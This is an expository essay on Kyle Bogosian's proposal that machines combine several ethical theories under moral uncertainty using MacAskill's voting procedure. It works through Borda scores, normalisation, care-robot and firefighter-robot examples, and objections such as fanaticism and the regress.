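# Kyle Bogosian's case for machines that act under moral uncertainty

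## Why Bogosian rejected building one ethical theory into machines

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines take moral considerations into account when they choose what to do. Researchers call such machines artificial moral agents. The subject matters most for systems that act without a person approving each step, such as driverless cars and autonomous weapons. But moral philosophers have long disagreed about what makes an act right. In *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines*, Bogosian (2017) argued that designers should stop trying to choose the correct theory and instead build machines that are "fundamentally uncertain about morality". These machines would have some confidence in each of several theories and use a voting procedure from the philosopher William MacAskill to combine the theories' verdicts into one choice.

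Bogosian's paper came out in December 2017 in a special issue of the journal *Minds and Machines* on ethics and artificial intelligence. In their introduction, *Minds and Machines Special Edition*, Boddington, Millican and Wooldridge trace the issue to a project with a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on the risks of advanced technology, and to a workshop they ran at the IJCAI conference in New York in July 2016. Bogosian's paper dealt with programming moral reasoning into machines, while the other three dealt with public talk about AI, automated trading and the law of robots.

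### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

Bogosian classified existing designs using a distinction from Allen, Smit and Wallach's *Artificial Morality*. In a top-down design, the engineer writes explicit decision rules into the machine, usually rules from an ethical theory. Most such theories belong to one of three families. According to utilitarianism, the right act is the one that most increases the total well-being of everyone it affects. Deontology is based on duties and prohibitions, some of which hold even when breaking them would do more good. Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle, ties right action to good character.

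Bogosian gave two top-down examples. The first was Kantian deontology, in a 2005 proposal by Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello for robots that reason in a formal logic of obligation and permission. The second was preference utilitarianism, which treats the satisfaction of preferences as the good to maximise. *Machine Ethics and Preference Utilitarianism* defends it as the most plausible account of the good for a machine. *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* describes Utilibot, a health-care robot that Cloos proposed in 2005, which illustrates what an engineer would have to build. Two components model the health of the person and of the surroundings, another attaches utilities to decisions, and a planner searches for the course of action with the best expected result for human safety and well-being.

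In a bottom-up design, the machine learns to tell moral from immoral behaviour without being given an ethical theory, as in the architectures that Bello and Bringsjord designed to mimic human intuitions. A more recent example is Delphi, a language model that Jiang and colleagues trained in 2021 on about 1.7 million everyday moral judgments. Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023) discuss it at length in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*. Hybrid designs combine top-down and bottom-up approaches. Bogosian cited one by Wiltshire, who drew on research into human heroism.

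### Being unsure about morality

Suppose that Alice has £20. She can spend it on a pleasant restaurant meal, or on four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows these facts, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she can't tell whether she may eat out or ought to give the money away (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020, *Moral Uncertainty*). Learning more about nets or malaria would not resolve her uncertainty. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, as opposed to uncertainty about the facts.

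A credence is the degree of confidence, from 0 to 1, that a moral theory is correct. Alice might have a credence of 0.3 in a demanding view on which she owes the money to the children, and 0.7 in a more relaxed one. The choiceworthiness of an act is how good or bad it is according to a given theory. Eating out is bad according to the demanding view but fine according to the relaxed one. A machine that is uncertain in Bogosian's sense has a credence in each theory, and a ranking or set of scores for its possible acts under each one.

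### Two complaints about disagreement

Bogosian gave two reasons against choosing the best ethical theory and building it into machines, which Takeshita and colleagues restate. Moral disagreement makes it hard for engineers, policymakers and philosophers to cooperate, and in some cases their discussion turns into plain ideological conflict. This practical objection should trouble even a designer who is sure which theory is true, since colleagues who reject that theory still have to work on the machine or regulate it.

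The other complaint is that if opinion divides widely among theories, whichever one the designer picks is unlikely to be right. Opinion does divide widely. Takeshita and colleagues cite a survey of philosophers in which 32 per cent favoured consequentialism (the wider family to which utilitarianism belongs), 31 per cent deontology and 37 per cent virtue ethics.

Disagreement alone doesn't make a view improbable, because one side may have better arguments. MacAskill and colleagues argue that when people who are equally intelligent, well read and reflective disagree, each should allow a reasonable chance that the others are right, perhaps because the others have had experiences or met arguments that would change one's mind. They add that people are generally overconfident. Subjects who claim to be 98 per cent certain of something are wrong about 30 per cent of the time. Those figures come from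 questions with checkable answers. Moral beliefs can't be checked in the same way, so extending the finding to ethics is an inference, though it seems fairly safe.

How much harm the wrong ethical theory would do depends on the machine. In *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, one of the works Bogosian built on, Brundage argued in 2014 that machine ethics could make ethical behaviour more likely but could never guarantee it, because of the nature of ethics, the limits of computation and the complexity of the world. According to the summary in *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs*, he thought a utilitarian design might be tolerable in a narrow application like Utilibot, but in a general-purpose system it could lead to intentional killing wherever killing saves more lives.

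### Why learning from people does not escape the problem

Training a machine on human judgments instead of a moral theory avoids these problems only where the judgments agree. Nearly everyone thinks it wrong to kill an innocent adult, and a machine can learn that from examples. But if six in ten annotators give one answer about when an embryo becomes a person and four give another, the examples contain nothing that would settle the dispute. The engineer can train the machine to follow the majority, report the split, or give some annotators more weight than others. Each of these is a moral decision, and the engineer has to find reasons for it outside the data.

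According to Takeshita and colleagues, Bogosian therefore thought that bottom-up methods were unlikely to resolve moral dilemmas or politically divisive issues. They add that a system that learns current common sense can't correct common sense when it is wrong, and that disputed cases have no agreed answer to test the system against.

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) make a similar argument about a newer technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model is trained to favour the kind they prefer. Somebody still has to decide whose ratings count and how to collect and combine them. Baum and Slavkovik conclude that pooling people's judgments only moves the moral problem, often to where it is harder to see.

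Hybrid designs have the same problem. Anderson and Anderson built one around W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties (duties that hold unless a weightier one overrides them) and used machine learning to set the priorities among the duties. *A Pluralist Hybrid Model For Moral AIs* points out that there is no good reason to think Ross's theory is better than its rivals, and that the learned priorities may reflect ordinary people's prejudices.

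The complaint has force in dilemmas and political disputes, where a top-down designer's choice of theory also matters most. It doesn't count against learning from people in the many cases where they agree.

### Does a probably wrong theory make a mixture better?

The objection that any single theory is probably wrong does not by itself favor a mixture of theories. Suppose a designer has a credence of 0.4 in utilitarianism, 0.35 in deontology and 0.25 in virtue ethics, and exactly one of them is correct. Utilitarianism is the best single pick, and Bogosian is right that it is probably wrong, since it has a 0.6 chance of being false. But a mixture of the three has no chance of being the correct theory, because it is not one of the three. If the aim were to build in the true theory, utilitarianism would be a better choice than the mixture.

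The case for mixing therefore has to rest on acts. Here the odds look different, because a machine with the wrong theory may still do the right thing. Utilitarians, Kantians and virtue ethicists would all tell a care robot not to steal from its patient. If each theory picks out one act as right, there are five possible patterns of agreement:

| Pattern of agreement | Chance that the utilitarian act is right | Chance that the act with most credence behind it is right |
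|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 1 | 1 |
| Utilitarianism and deontology agree | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Utilitarianism and virtue ethics agree | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Deontology and virtue ethics agree against utilitarianism | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| All three differ | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Choosing the act with the most total credence behind it never does worse than following the most likely theory, and it does better in one row. The size of that gain depends on how often the two less likely theories agree with each other against the most likely one.

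Bogosian's procedure also takes account of how much better one act is than another, wherever a theory gives that information, so it can choose an act that is probably not the right one. This is an improvement only if a decision-maker should weigh what is at stake on each theory as well as how likely the theory is. MacAskill and colleagues defend that premise with an example. In it, a decision-maker has a credence of 0.51 in a theory on which act A is permissible and act B is slightly wrong, and 0.49 in a rival theory on which A is gravely wrong and B is permissible. A is more likely to be right, but choosing it seems reckless. If a slight wrong counts as 1 and a grave one as 100, figures chosen only for illustration, A has an expected wrongness of 49 and B has 0.51.

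Their more general argument is that people already reason this way about facts, and that the two kinds of uncertainty can be hard to tell apart. Sophie is sure she ought not to eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She may not know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what personhood requires. It would be odd if she had to find out before deciding whether to eat chicken.

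The illustrative 100 is the weak spot because it assumes a common scale for comparing wrongs across theories, and rival theories don't provide one. In *Moral uncertainty*, a blog post that Bogosian cites, Bostrom (2009) shows that the problem arises even within utilitarianism. Creating a person who is happy, but less happy than the people already alive, might raise total happiness by 5 units and lower average happiness by 2. Someone who gives some credence to both total and average utilitarianism has no obvious way to weigh the gain against the loss.

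### A stronger argument against the single pick

Bostrom's example also raises the question of what counts as one theory. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Which consequentialism?*, another of Bogosian's sources, showed that consequentialism contains many "free variables", points on which intuitions conflict and a designer has to choose a setting. With the earlier credences of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the designer might notice that the 0.4 is split equally between total and average utilitarianism. Each then has 0.2, and deontology, at 0.35, becomes the favourite. The machine's behaviour would change because the designer drew a finer distinction, even though confidence in utilitarianism as a whole had not fallen. MacAskill and colleagues raise this objection to the rule of following one's favourite theory, and it seems a stronger objection than the chance that the chosen theory is wrong.

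To defend the rule of following the theory one finds most credible, Gustafsson and Torpman proposed counting two theories as one only if the decision-maker is certain never to face a choice on which they diverge. But this splits each theory into many versions, each with only a small share of the credence. MacAskill and colleagues imagine someone with a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits to the worse off count for more. Under the rule, she must follow utilitarianism even though her combined credence in the prioritarian theories is 0.98.

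Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, later turned against the rule himself because in some cases it leads, over a sequence of choices, to results with lower expected moral value according to every theory the person has any credence in. He found the same fault in rival rules that avoid comparing value across theories, including the points rule and the normalisation on which Bogosian's procedure relies. The objections to following a single theory are therefore good, but they don't by themselves show that Bogosian's procedure chooses better.

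### Where the idea of a mixture came from

Bostrom had sketched an alternative to choosing a single theory, a metaphor he was developing with Toby Ord. In it, each moral theory sends delegates to a parliament in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the decision-maker acts on the result. The option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the vote, which keeps a bare majority from deciding everything. Delegates for a theory with little support can then win on the issues most important to that theory by conceding others. Someone with 90 per cent credence in egoism and 10 per cent in total utilitarianism might live selfishly but give part of their income to research on existential risks. Newberry and Ord (2021) later turned the metaphor into a more definite proposal in *The Parliamentary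 Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

A parliament of imaginary negotiators is hard to program. Bogosian found something closer to an algorithm in MacAskill (2014), an Oxford doctoral thesis titled *Normative Uncertainty*. The thesis formally defines a decision under moral uncertainty in terms of a decision-maker, a time, a set of options, a set of theories and a credence in each theory. MacAskill argued for treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, and he dealt at length with two obstacles to doing so, theories that only rank acts and theories with no common scale. In a 2016 article in the journal *Mind*, he developed a comparison with elections that treats each theory as a voter and the credence in it as the size of its vote.

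## How the procedure turns several theories into one ranking

A machine needs a list of actions, a list of moral theories and a credence in each theory before it can hold a vote among the theories. The actions must be mutually exclusive and cover everything the machine could do at that moment, and the credences must add up to 1.

The simplest way to combine the theories is to multiply each theory's score for an action by the credence in that theory and add up the results. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus treat this sum as the core of the framework in *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) and set aside its extensions for different types of theory. But most of Bogosian's procedure consists of those extensions, because the plain sum makes sense only if every theory supplies numbers on the same scale.

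### Three kinds of theory

Some theories share a scale. For example, one version of utilitarianism counts only human well-being, and another counts the well-being of all sentient creatures. MacAskill points out that the natural way to compare them is to suppose that human well-being has the same value on both. Such theories are cardinal, meaning that they specify how much better one act is than another, and comparable, meaning that they use the same units.

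Other cardinal theories have no such common unit. MacAskill and colleagues try and fail to find one for utilitarianism and prioritarianism. Suppose a drug gives a person nine more years of life, and the prioritarian theory values a life at the square root of its length. For someone aged 16, the gain is 9 on the utilitarian theory and √25 − √16 = 1 on the prioritarian one, which suggests an exchange rate of nine to one. For someone aged 64, the prioritarian gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, so the rate is about 16.5 to one. Differences in value are precise within each theory, but no single rate converts one theory's values into the other's.

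The scale of a cardinal theory's scores is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change the theory, but it gives the theory ten times the influence in a plain sum.

Ordinal theories only rank actions. Kant's ethics is a plausible example. Under it, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it doesn't seem to make sense to ask which gap is larger. The numbers 3, 2, 1 and 1000, 2, 1 represent this ranking equally well, so an average that includes them depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

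### The four steps

Takeshita and colleagues restate Bogosian's procedure in four steps. In simplified notation, *c* is the credence in a theory and *s*(a) is the theory's score for action a.

The machine first merges the comparable cardinal theories into one. The merged theory M gets their combined credence, and its score for each action is their credence-weighted average:

cₘ = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ

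sₘ(a) = [c₁s₁(a) + c₂s₂(a) + … + cₖsₖ(a)] ÷ cₘ

Next, it turns each ordinal ranking into numbers with a Borda score, a device from voting theory:

s(a) = (number of actions ranked below a) − (number ranked above a)

With three actions and no ties, the Borda scores are 2, 0 and −2. The procedure skips this step for incomparable cardinal theories because Borda scores would discard the relative sizes of the gaps between actions. For example, original scores of 10, 9 and 0 would become 2, 0 and −2, making the two gaps equal.

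The third step is normalisation. The machine divides each theory's scores by σ, their standard deviation (a measure of how far they spread around their average) over a representative collection of actions that Bogosian called the "general set":

n(a) = s(a) ÷ σ

If a theory rates every action in that set equally, σ is zero and the machine leaves the scores alone. Finally, it adds up the normalised scores by credence and picks the action with the highest total:

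total(a) = c₁n₁(a) + c₂n₂(a) + …

### A worked example

Suppose a care robot's patient refuses a pill. The robot can tell the family (A), keep reminding the patient (B) or drop the matter (C). It has some credence in each of four theories. The numbers are invented for illustration.

T1 (credence 0.3) and T2 (credence 0.2) are comparable, so their scores are merged. T1 scores A, B and C as 10, 5 and 0, while T2 scores them as 0, 5 and 5. The merged score for A is (0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) ÷ 0.5 = 6, and the same formula gives 5 for B and 2 for C. T3 (credence 0.25) is ordinal and ranks B first, C second and A third. T4 (credence 0.25) is cardinal but incomparable with the others, and it scores A, B and C as 0, 100 and 50. The three actions also serve as the general set. Each cell in the table shows a score before and after normalisation.

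| Theory | Credence | σ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 and T2 merged | 0.5 | 1.70 | 6 → 3.53 | 5 → 2.94 | 2 → 1.18 |
| T3 (Borda scores) | 0.25 | 1.63 | −2 → −1.22 | 2 → 1.22 | 0 → 0 |
| T4 | 0.25 | 40.82 | 0 → 0 | 100 → 2.45 | 50 → 1.22 |
| Total | | | 1.46 | 2.39 | 0.89 |

B wins, although T1, the most trusted theory, favours A. The merged theory also ranks A first, but only by a small margin, while T3 and T4 rank B first and A last.

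Without normalisation the totals would be 2.5, 28 and 13.5. B would still win, but T4 would determine the whole ranking with a quarter of the credence, only because its numbers are large. B's win also doesn't depend much on the exact scale, since A would overtake B only if the merged theory's normalised scores were more than four times as large.

### Why Borda scores?

Borda scores are one of many ways to turn rankings into a decision. MacAskill and colleagues begin their case for them with the example of a judge, Julia, who is very confident that a defendant is innocent. An angry crowd outside will riot if she acquits him, and people will die. She can convict (A), call for a retrial (B) or acquit (C). She has a credence of 0.35 in a theory that ranks A over B over C, 0.34 in one that ranks B over C over A, and 0.31 in one that ranks C over B over A. Conviction is the act most likely to be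 right, but the other two theories rank it last. A retrial has the highest credence-weighted Borda score, at 0.68, followed by acquittal at −0.08 and conviction at −0.60.

Voting theorists often prefer a different family of methods, which elect any option that would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. These methods also choose the retrial. MacAskill and colleagues reject them because becoming more confident in a view can lead to a result that is worse according to that view. In one of their cases, a military commander divides her credence among five moral views, and a method of this family selects option D. After new arguments make her more confident in a view that ranks D above B, the method selects B. Hervé Moulin proved that every method in the family has this flaw, and Borda scoring does not. The flaw matters for a machine whose designers expect to revise its credences.

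Another result, by H. P. Young, is that among methods that award points by rank, only the Borda rule declares a tie among all the options whenever, for each pair, either option is equally likely to be better. That condition is open to question, because someone split evenly between ranking A over B over C and ranking C over B over A might sensibly choose B to be sure of avoiding the worst option. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this is a form of risk aversion, and that a person who doesn't avoid risk when theories give numerical values shouldn't start when they give only rankings. The reply seems right about consistency, but it won't persuade anyone who is averse to moral risk in both cases.

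### Why the standard deviation?

Normalisation aims to give theories what MacAskill calls "equal say", so that theories with equal credence have equal influence. Ted Lockhart had proposed giving every theory the same distance between its best and worst scores. MacAskill objects with a case in which Sophie has a credence of 0.99 in a form of utilitarianism and 0.01 in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. The utilitarian scale is very long, with forcing ten billion people to live in agony at the bottom. The absolutist theory puts almost every act at one of two levels, permitted or forbidden. If the two scales must have the same length, a lie is as bad on the absolutist theory as the agony of ten billion people is on the utilitarian one, and Sophie may not lie to a murderer to save her family. Dividing by the standard deviation does better because it takes all the scores into account. A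 theory whose scores cluster at the two ends has a large standard deviation relative to its range, so it ends up with a shorter scale than a theory whose scores are spread more evenly.

Two formal arguments also support giving every theory's scores the same standard deviation. The first is that a theory that rates all options equally has no influence on any choice, so one can measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from that indifference. If this is measured as ordinary geometric distance, theories have equal influence when their scores have the same standard deviation. The second argument considers how much a tiny increase in the decision-maker's credence in a theory would improve the resulting choices, as scored by that theory. Making this improvement equal for all theories also gives their scores the same standard deviation.

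Neither argument is conclusive. MacAskill conceded in his thesis that another reasonable notion of distance would favour a different measure of spread, the average distance from the median, but he thought the second argument settled the matter. Later, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, he, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord found that rival measures could pass either test under assumptions they considered reasonable. Only the standard deviation passed both, and they favoured it only tentatively. A collaborator on the search for a principled method wrote in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that "in a certain sense, this work failed". The standard deviation is therefore a sensible default, but choosing another measure of spread would not be an obvious mistake.

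### A flaw in merging first

MacAskill once combined theories in stages, but gave this up because Cotton-Barratt had noticed that an option could win because the decision-maker stopped believing a theory that favoured it. Suppose she has a credence of 4/9 in an ordinal theory that ranks A over B over C. She has 2/9 in a cardinal theory that scores A, B and C at 20, 10 and 0, and 3/9 in a comparable one that scores them at 0, 10 and 20. The staged method first averages the two cardinal theories, weighted by credence, which gives scores of 8, 10 and 12. It then keeps only the order of those scores, with 5/9 of the credence behind it, and C wins. But if she loses all confidence in the cardinal theory that favours A, and the other two theories keep their proportions, A wins.

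MacAskill's remedy was to normalise all the scores at once, using their spread on the shared scale (here 20, 10, 0, 0, 10 and 20). But in the version that Takeshita and colleagues give, σ is the standard deviation of the merged scores. The merged scores are close together because the theories disagree, so dividing by their small standard deviation enlarges the remaining difference again. The four steps therefore bring the problem back when the three actions are the general set. C beats A by 3.54 to 3.27, but A beats C by 0.70 to 0.35 once the decision-maker drops the theory that favours A.

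With MacAskill's divisor, A wins both times. In the care-robot example, the same change keeps B first but moves C narrowly ahead of A. The fix is easy, and anyone who builds the procedure should include it.

### Two simpler rules

Under the rule known as "my favourite theory", the robot would follow T1 and tell the family. The best argument for the rule is that it treats ordinal and cardinal theories alike and requires no common scale, measure of spread or general set. Edward Gracely, whom MacAskill and colleagues quote, argued in 1996 that trying to weigh the importance that rival theories attach to an act is "ultimately meaningless and fruitless". If he is right, the totals of 1.46 and 2.39 are meaningless, and the robot has only the most probable theory to go by.

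The rule also guarantees that the machine's action is right according to at least one moral theory, which a weighted sum of the theories does not. MacAskill describes a doctor who can use a drug to cure one human patient or two chimpanzees, or split it, which would cure the human almost completely and the chimpanzees partly. She thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees' welfare matters as much as ours and that it doesn't matter at all. Splitting the drug is wrong on both views, since each has a better option, yet a weighted sum ranks it highest. MacAskill counts this in favour of weighing, but an engineer who has to explain the machine's choice to an inquiry might not.

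The rule's drawback is that it ignores everything below the top of one theory's list. In the care-robot example, B is best or joint best on theories that together have 0.7 of the credence. Gustafsson has suggested a broader version of the rule, in which a decision-maker treats comparable theories as a single block and follows the block with the most credence. That version would still choose A, because the merged theory has half the credence and scores A at 6 and B at 5. The robot would therefore give up the action that is best on the theories with the other half of the credence, for a gain that is small even on the merged theory. Since B would win on a wide range of scales, a defender of A has to reject weighing altogether, as Gracely does, rather than just dispute the use of the standard deviation.

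Maximin, the other simple rule, picks the act whose worst score is highest. It compares levels across theories, so it needs a common zero as well as a common unit. If we shift each theory's normalised scores so that they average zero, the worst score is −1.22 for A, 0.39 for B and −1.37 for C. Maximin therefore chooses B too, but it ignores the credences. If they change to 0.54 in T1, 0.36 in T2 and 0.05 each in T3 and T4, the four-step procedure chooses A, by 3.12 to 2.83, while maximin still chooses B. Maximin has some appeal for a designer who has no idea what credences to assign. If the designer has even rough credences, maximin seems to waste that information, because a theory the designer considers almost certainly false can rule out an act as easily as the most plausible one.

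### What belongs in the general set

The example used its three actions as the general set to keep the arithmetic short. According to Takeshita and colleagues, Bogosian wanted a wider set, so that the machine would take account of how much an action matters by each theory's own standards. In a utilitarian choice among causing no pinpricks, one or two, normalising over those three options alone gives the scores exactly the same spread as in a choice among causing no deaths, a million or two million. If the set includes both kinds of choice, the pinprick options score almost the same, and other theories can determine which one the machine chooses.

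The set of actions used to calculate the standard deviations can change the outcome. Suppose that, over a wider set, the standard deviation is 0.5 for the merged theory's scores and 400 for T4's, while nothing changes for T3. The choice about the pill then matters a lot on the merged theory and little on T4, so A wins by 5.69 to 5.37.

Deciding what the set should contain is much harder. In his thesis, MacAskill tentatively preferred to normalise over all conceivable options. Some of them must count for more than others, since there are infinitely many and one can describe the same option in more or less detail. He listed several possible bases for these weights, including the length of the shortest description of a possible world and the probabilities one would give to different worlds before seeing any evidence. He left the choice open and relied on our intuitive grasp of how large an option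 is, which a machine doesn't have.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proposes averaging over the sets of options that the decision-maker might face, weighted by the prior probability of facing each. A single list of all conceivable options is unsuitable because, on many theories, the worth of an act depends on what else is available. Normalising within each decision can also produce cycles, with A ranked over B, B over C, and C over A. MacAskill and colleagues nevertheless tentatively favoured using only the options at hand. They argue that people can at least roughly list those options, whereas nobody can say where an act ranks among everything conceivable.

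MacAskill knew about this difficulty in 2014 but set it aside, saying that he was describing what makes a choice right, not how to arrive at one. An engineer can't set it aside, because the machine has to compute σ before it acts. For a robot with a narrow job, a record of the choices it usually faces might work as the general set, though someone would still have to decide which choices to include. Takeshita and colleagues found representative actions too difficult to select, so they normalised over the available actions.

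## Objections to letting theories vote, and the replies

The care robot in the worked example used made-up credences. The designer of a real one would need some basis for setting them, and the philosophy behind the procedure gives little help. MacAskill and colleagues argue that people should be fairly unsure about ethics, but they leave open how much credence each theory deserves.

### Where the credences come from

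One obvious source of weights for the theories is opinion among philosophers. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports on a 2020 survey that followed up a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers at 99 departments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand. In the survey figures given earlier, no family of ethical theories had more than 37 per cent support. A machine could not use such figures directly, because deontology and virtue ethics are families, and the designer would have to divide each family's share among specific theories that can score or rank a robot's actions. A survey of philosophers also leaves out nearly everyone the machine will affect.

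The share of philosophers who endorse a theory is also not the same as the probability that the theory is true. Suppose that each of 100 philosophers has a credence of 0.6 in consequentialism and 0.4 in deontology. If a survey asks which they favour, all 100 will answer consequentialism. A machine that takes its credences from the survey will then assign 1 to consequentialism and 0 to deontology, even though every philosopher surveyed is uncertain.

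It is unclear what it means to assign a probability to a moral theory. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, considers the claim that utilitarianism has a 35 per cent chance of being true. Basic moral claims seem to be true or false necessarily and at all times, so the number can't be a frequency or a chance like that of a coin landing heads. Sepielli also rejects reading it as someone's level of confidence, because a Nazi's confidence in his moral outlook doesn't excuse what he does, and concludes that the probabilities must be independent of what anyone believes.

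Sepielli gives an example of what could raise or lower the probability of a moral claim. Some philosophers hold that harm we intend is harder to justify than harm we merely foresee. If they are wrong, there is one less reason not to push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley, and it becomes more likely, though not certain, that we ought to push him. Sepielli doesn't settle which moral truths can serve as evidence for others, given that careful thought could in principle reveal them all. A designer therefore has some idea of how to adjust the probabilities but no method for setting them.

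Some computer scientists instead base credence in a theory on the share of people who support it. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, define credence as the extent to which a society advocates a theory. Martinho and colleagues represent moral differences in society as a small number of classes with distinct preferences. Researchers can measure such shares without taking a view about moral truth.

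Weighting moral theories by the share of people who accept them, rather than by their probability of being true, changes the case for the procedure. A sound refutation of a popular theory should lower its probability at once, but its share falls only as people accept the refutation. The argument for weighing stakes also depends on probability. Sepielli imagines a 1-in-1,000 chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, and a million-dollar device that could deflect it. We should obviously build the device, because the asteroid might be coming. If one person in a thousand expected an asteroid on no evidence, we would have no such reason. A designer who uses shares needs a different justification, presumably that people with different moral views deserve a say in what the machine does.

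Whichever kind of number the designer uses, it will be rough, but a rough number can be enough to settle a decision. In the care-robot example, suppose we keep the ratio of T1 to T2 fixed and divide the remaining credence equally between T3 and T4. Reminding the patient ranks first until the combined credence in T1 and T2 reaches about 0.81. A designer can run this check on any decision and look more closely at the credences where a small change would alter the result.

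### Truth, fairness and absolute rules

Boddington and colleagues, who edited the special issue, doubted that there is a correct moral theory for the credences to be about. In their view, the approach seems to assume that one exists and that each theory proposed so far has some probability of being it. They think many moral theorists would reject this picture, which resembles one account of how science searches for truth.

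MacAskill and colleagues reply that people are plainly unsure about morality, and that this is a problem for non-cognitivists, who think moral judgments express attitudes rather than beliefs that could be true. They also allow credences in single moral claims, such as that killing is no worse than letting die, so the method doesn't require a complete theory of ethics. It does require moral claims that can be right or wrong, unless the designer replaces credences with shares.

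Bogosian asks whether methods of deciding between theories are fair. The editors reply that this question may presuppose a shared understanding of fairness. They also say it sometimes looks more political than moral, because it concerns how to judge between the claims of people who advocate different theories, and the best moral answer may be different. Sepielli makes a similar point about Lockhart's rule of giving every theory the same range. He argues that no one can treat a moral theory fairly or unfairly, and that any scale imposed from outside makes our reasons for action depend on which method we happened to choose.

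That counts against using the standard deviation too. MacAskill and colleagues reply that they don't claim to have discovered how incomparable theories really compare, and only want a principled way to decide when no comparison exists. This justifies using some method of normalisation, but "equal say" remains a metaphor. If credences are the shares of people who hold each theory, "equal say" becomes literal, and its fairness is a political question, as the editors suspected.

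They also thought that the method suits consequentialists, who are more open to compromise than absolutists. The following example supports their view. Suppose that Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has a credence of 0.99 in utilitarianism and 0.01 in a theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences. If we represent the wrong of lying as infinite, any credence above zero in that theory rules out the lie. But Doug should presumably also give some credence to a theory on which letting the ten people die is infinitely wrong. Both options are then infinitely bad, so we can't rank them by adding up their expected values.

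MacAskill and colleagues suggest treating the absolutist theory as only a ranking and giving it Borda scores. This stops it from dominating the decision, but other theories can then outvote it, and an absolutist will say that a prohibition is not absolute if a vote can override it. MacAskill and colleagues admit that their account would also use expected values for a theory about risk that rejects them, such as one that requires guarding against the worst outcome.

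### The regress, and keeping a person in charge

People who disagree about moral theories will probably also disagree about how much credence to give each one, then about how to settle that disagreement, and so on. Boddington and colleagues report that Bogosian considered this objection and admitted that there would be some errors, but held that there was no alternative. They point to a familiar alternative, always keeping a human in the loop.

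How well this alternative works depends on the machine. A care robot can call a nurse about a refused pill, and she can talk to the patient and answer for the decision afterwards. A car that has half a second to brake can't consult anyone. The nurse may be as unsure about ethics as the robot's designers were, so involving her doesn't remove the uncertainty. But for slow decisions, it seems wrong to say there is no alternative.

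A related regress arises because someone who doesn't know which moral theory is right may also doubt that Borda scores are the right way to combine theories, and may not know how to handle that doubt either. MacAskill and colleagues reply that although a person could be uncertain at any given level, it doesn't follow that anyone could be uncertain at every level at once. They sketch a scheme in which people go up the levels until they reach a rule they don't doubt, and follow it. They concede that every such scheme must at some point apply to people who reject it, since someone could doubt even the rule "deal with moral uncertainty however you see fit."

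Sepielli adds that decisions under factual uncertainty face the same regress, and that rival rules often lead to the same act. In the care robot example, the four-step procedure, maximin and the rule of choosing the act most likely to be right all lead to reminding the patient, and only following the single most credible theory leads to a different act. In a machine, the regress ends where the programmers stop writing rules, so the practical question is whether they can defend the last rule.

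### The firefighter robot

Fanaticism occurs when a theory held with very low credence controls a decision because it assigns enormous stakes. Infinite wrongs are the extreme case, but large finite numbers are enough. Szabo and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that reaches a smoke-filled hallway about five minutes before the human firefighters. One person has collapsed in the burning room on the right, and there is a 50 per cent chance that four residents are still behind a closed door on the left. The robot can protect the one person by controlling the flames or break down the door just in time for the crew, but it can't do both.

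A utilitarian theory favours the left room, where the expected number of lives saved is two. A deontological theory imposes a duty to save a person in immediate danger, so it favours the right room. The table shows the scores that Szabo and colleagues assign and two ways of combining them. Philosophers call the plain credence-weighted sum "maximising expected choiceworthiness", or MEC.

| Option | Utilitarianism (credence 0.99) | Deontology (credence 0.01) | MEC | Sum after normalising each theory |
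|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 | −2.00 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 | −3.96 |

Under MEC, the robot goes right, as recommended by deontology, which has a credence of only 0.01. Any credence in deontology above about 0.00011 would give the same result, because the gap between its two scores is 9,000 times as large as the gap between utilitarianism's.

If the theories are incomparable, Bogosian's procedure reverses the choice. Dividing each theory's scores by their standard deviation over these two options, which is 0.5 for utilitarianism and 4,500 for deontology, gives the totals in the last column. But if the theories are comparable, the procedure merges them before it normalises. The merged scores are −100.99 and −11.98, and dividing both by the same number can't change their order, so the robot still goes right.

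The result isn't secure for incomparable theories either. When two theories disagree about only two options, normalising over those options makes the gap between the scores exactly 2 on each theory, so the theory with more credence always wins, whatever the stakes. Normalising over a wider general set makes the stakes matter again, but may also bring back fanaticism. If the set includes choices that affect hundreds of lives, so that the utilitarian standard deviation rises to 100 while deontology's stays at 4,500, the right room wins again, with a score of −0.022 against −0.032.

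Szabo and colleagues deny that normalisation can remove the difference in scale, because they take the large numbers to represent the real force of an obligation. They point out that international law forbids torture even when torture is the only way to prevent an existential catastrophe. Utilitarianism can also produce extreme numbers when it counts the far future. In their mathematics, Szabo and colleagues assume that all the theories already share a scale, which leaves nothing to normalise. But they don't show that such a scale exists, and MacAskill and colleagues use utilitarianism and a rights-based theory as their example of two theories whose stakes nobody can compare.

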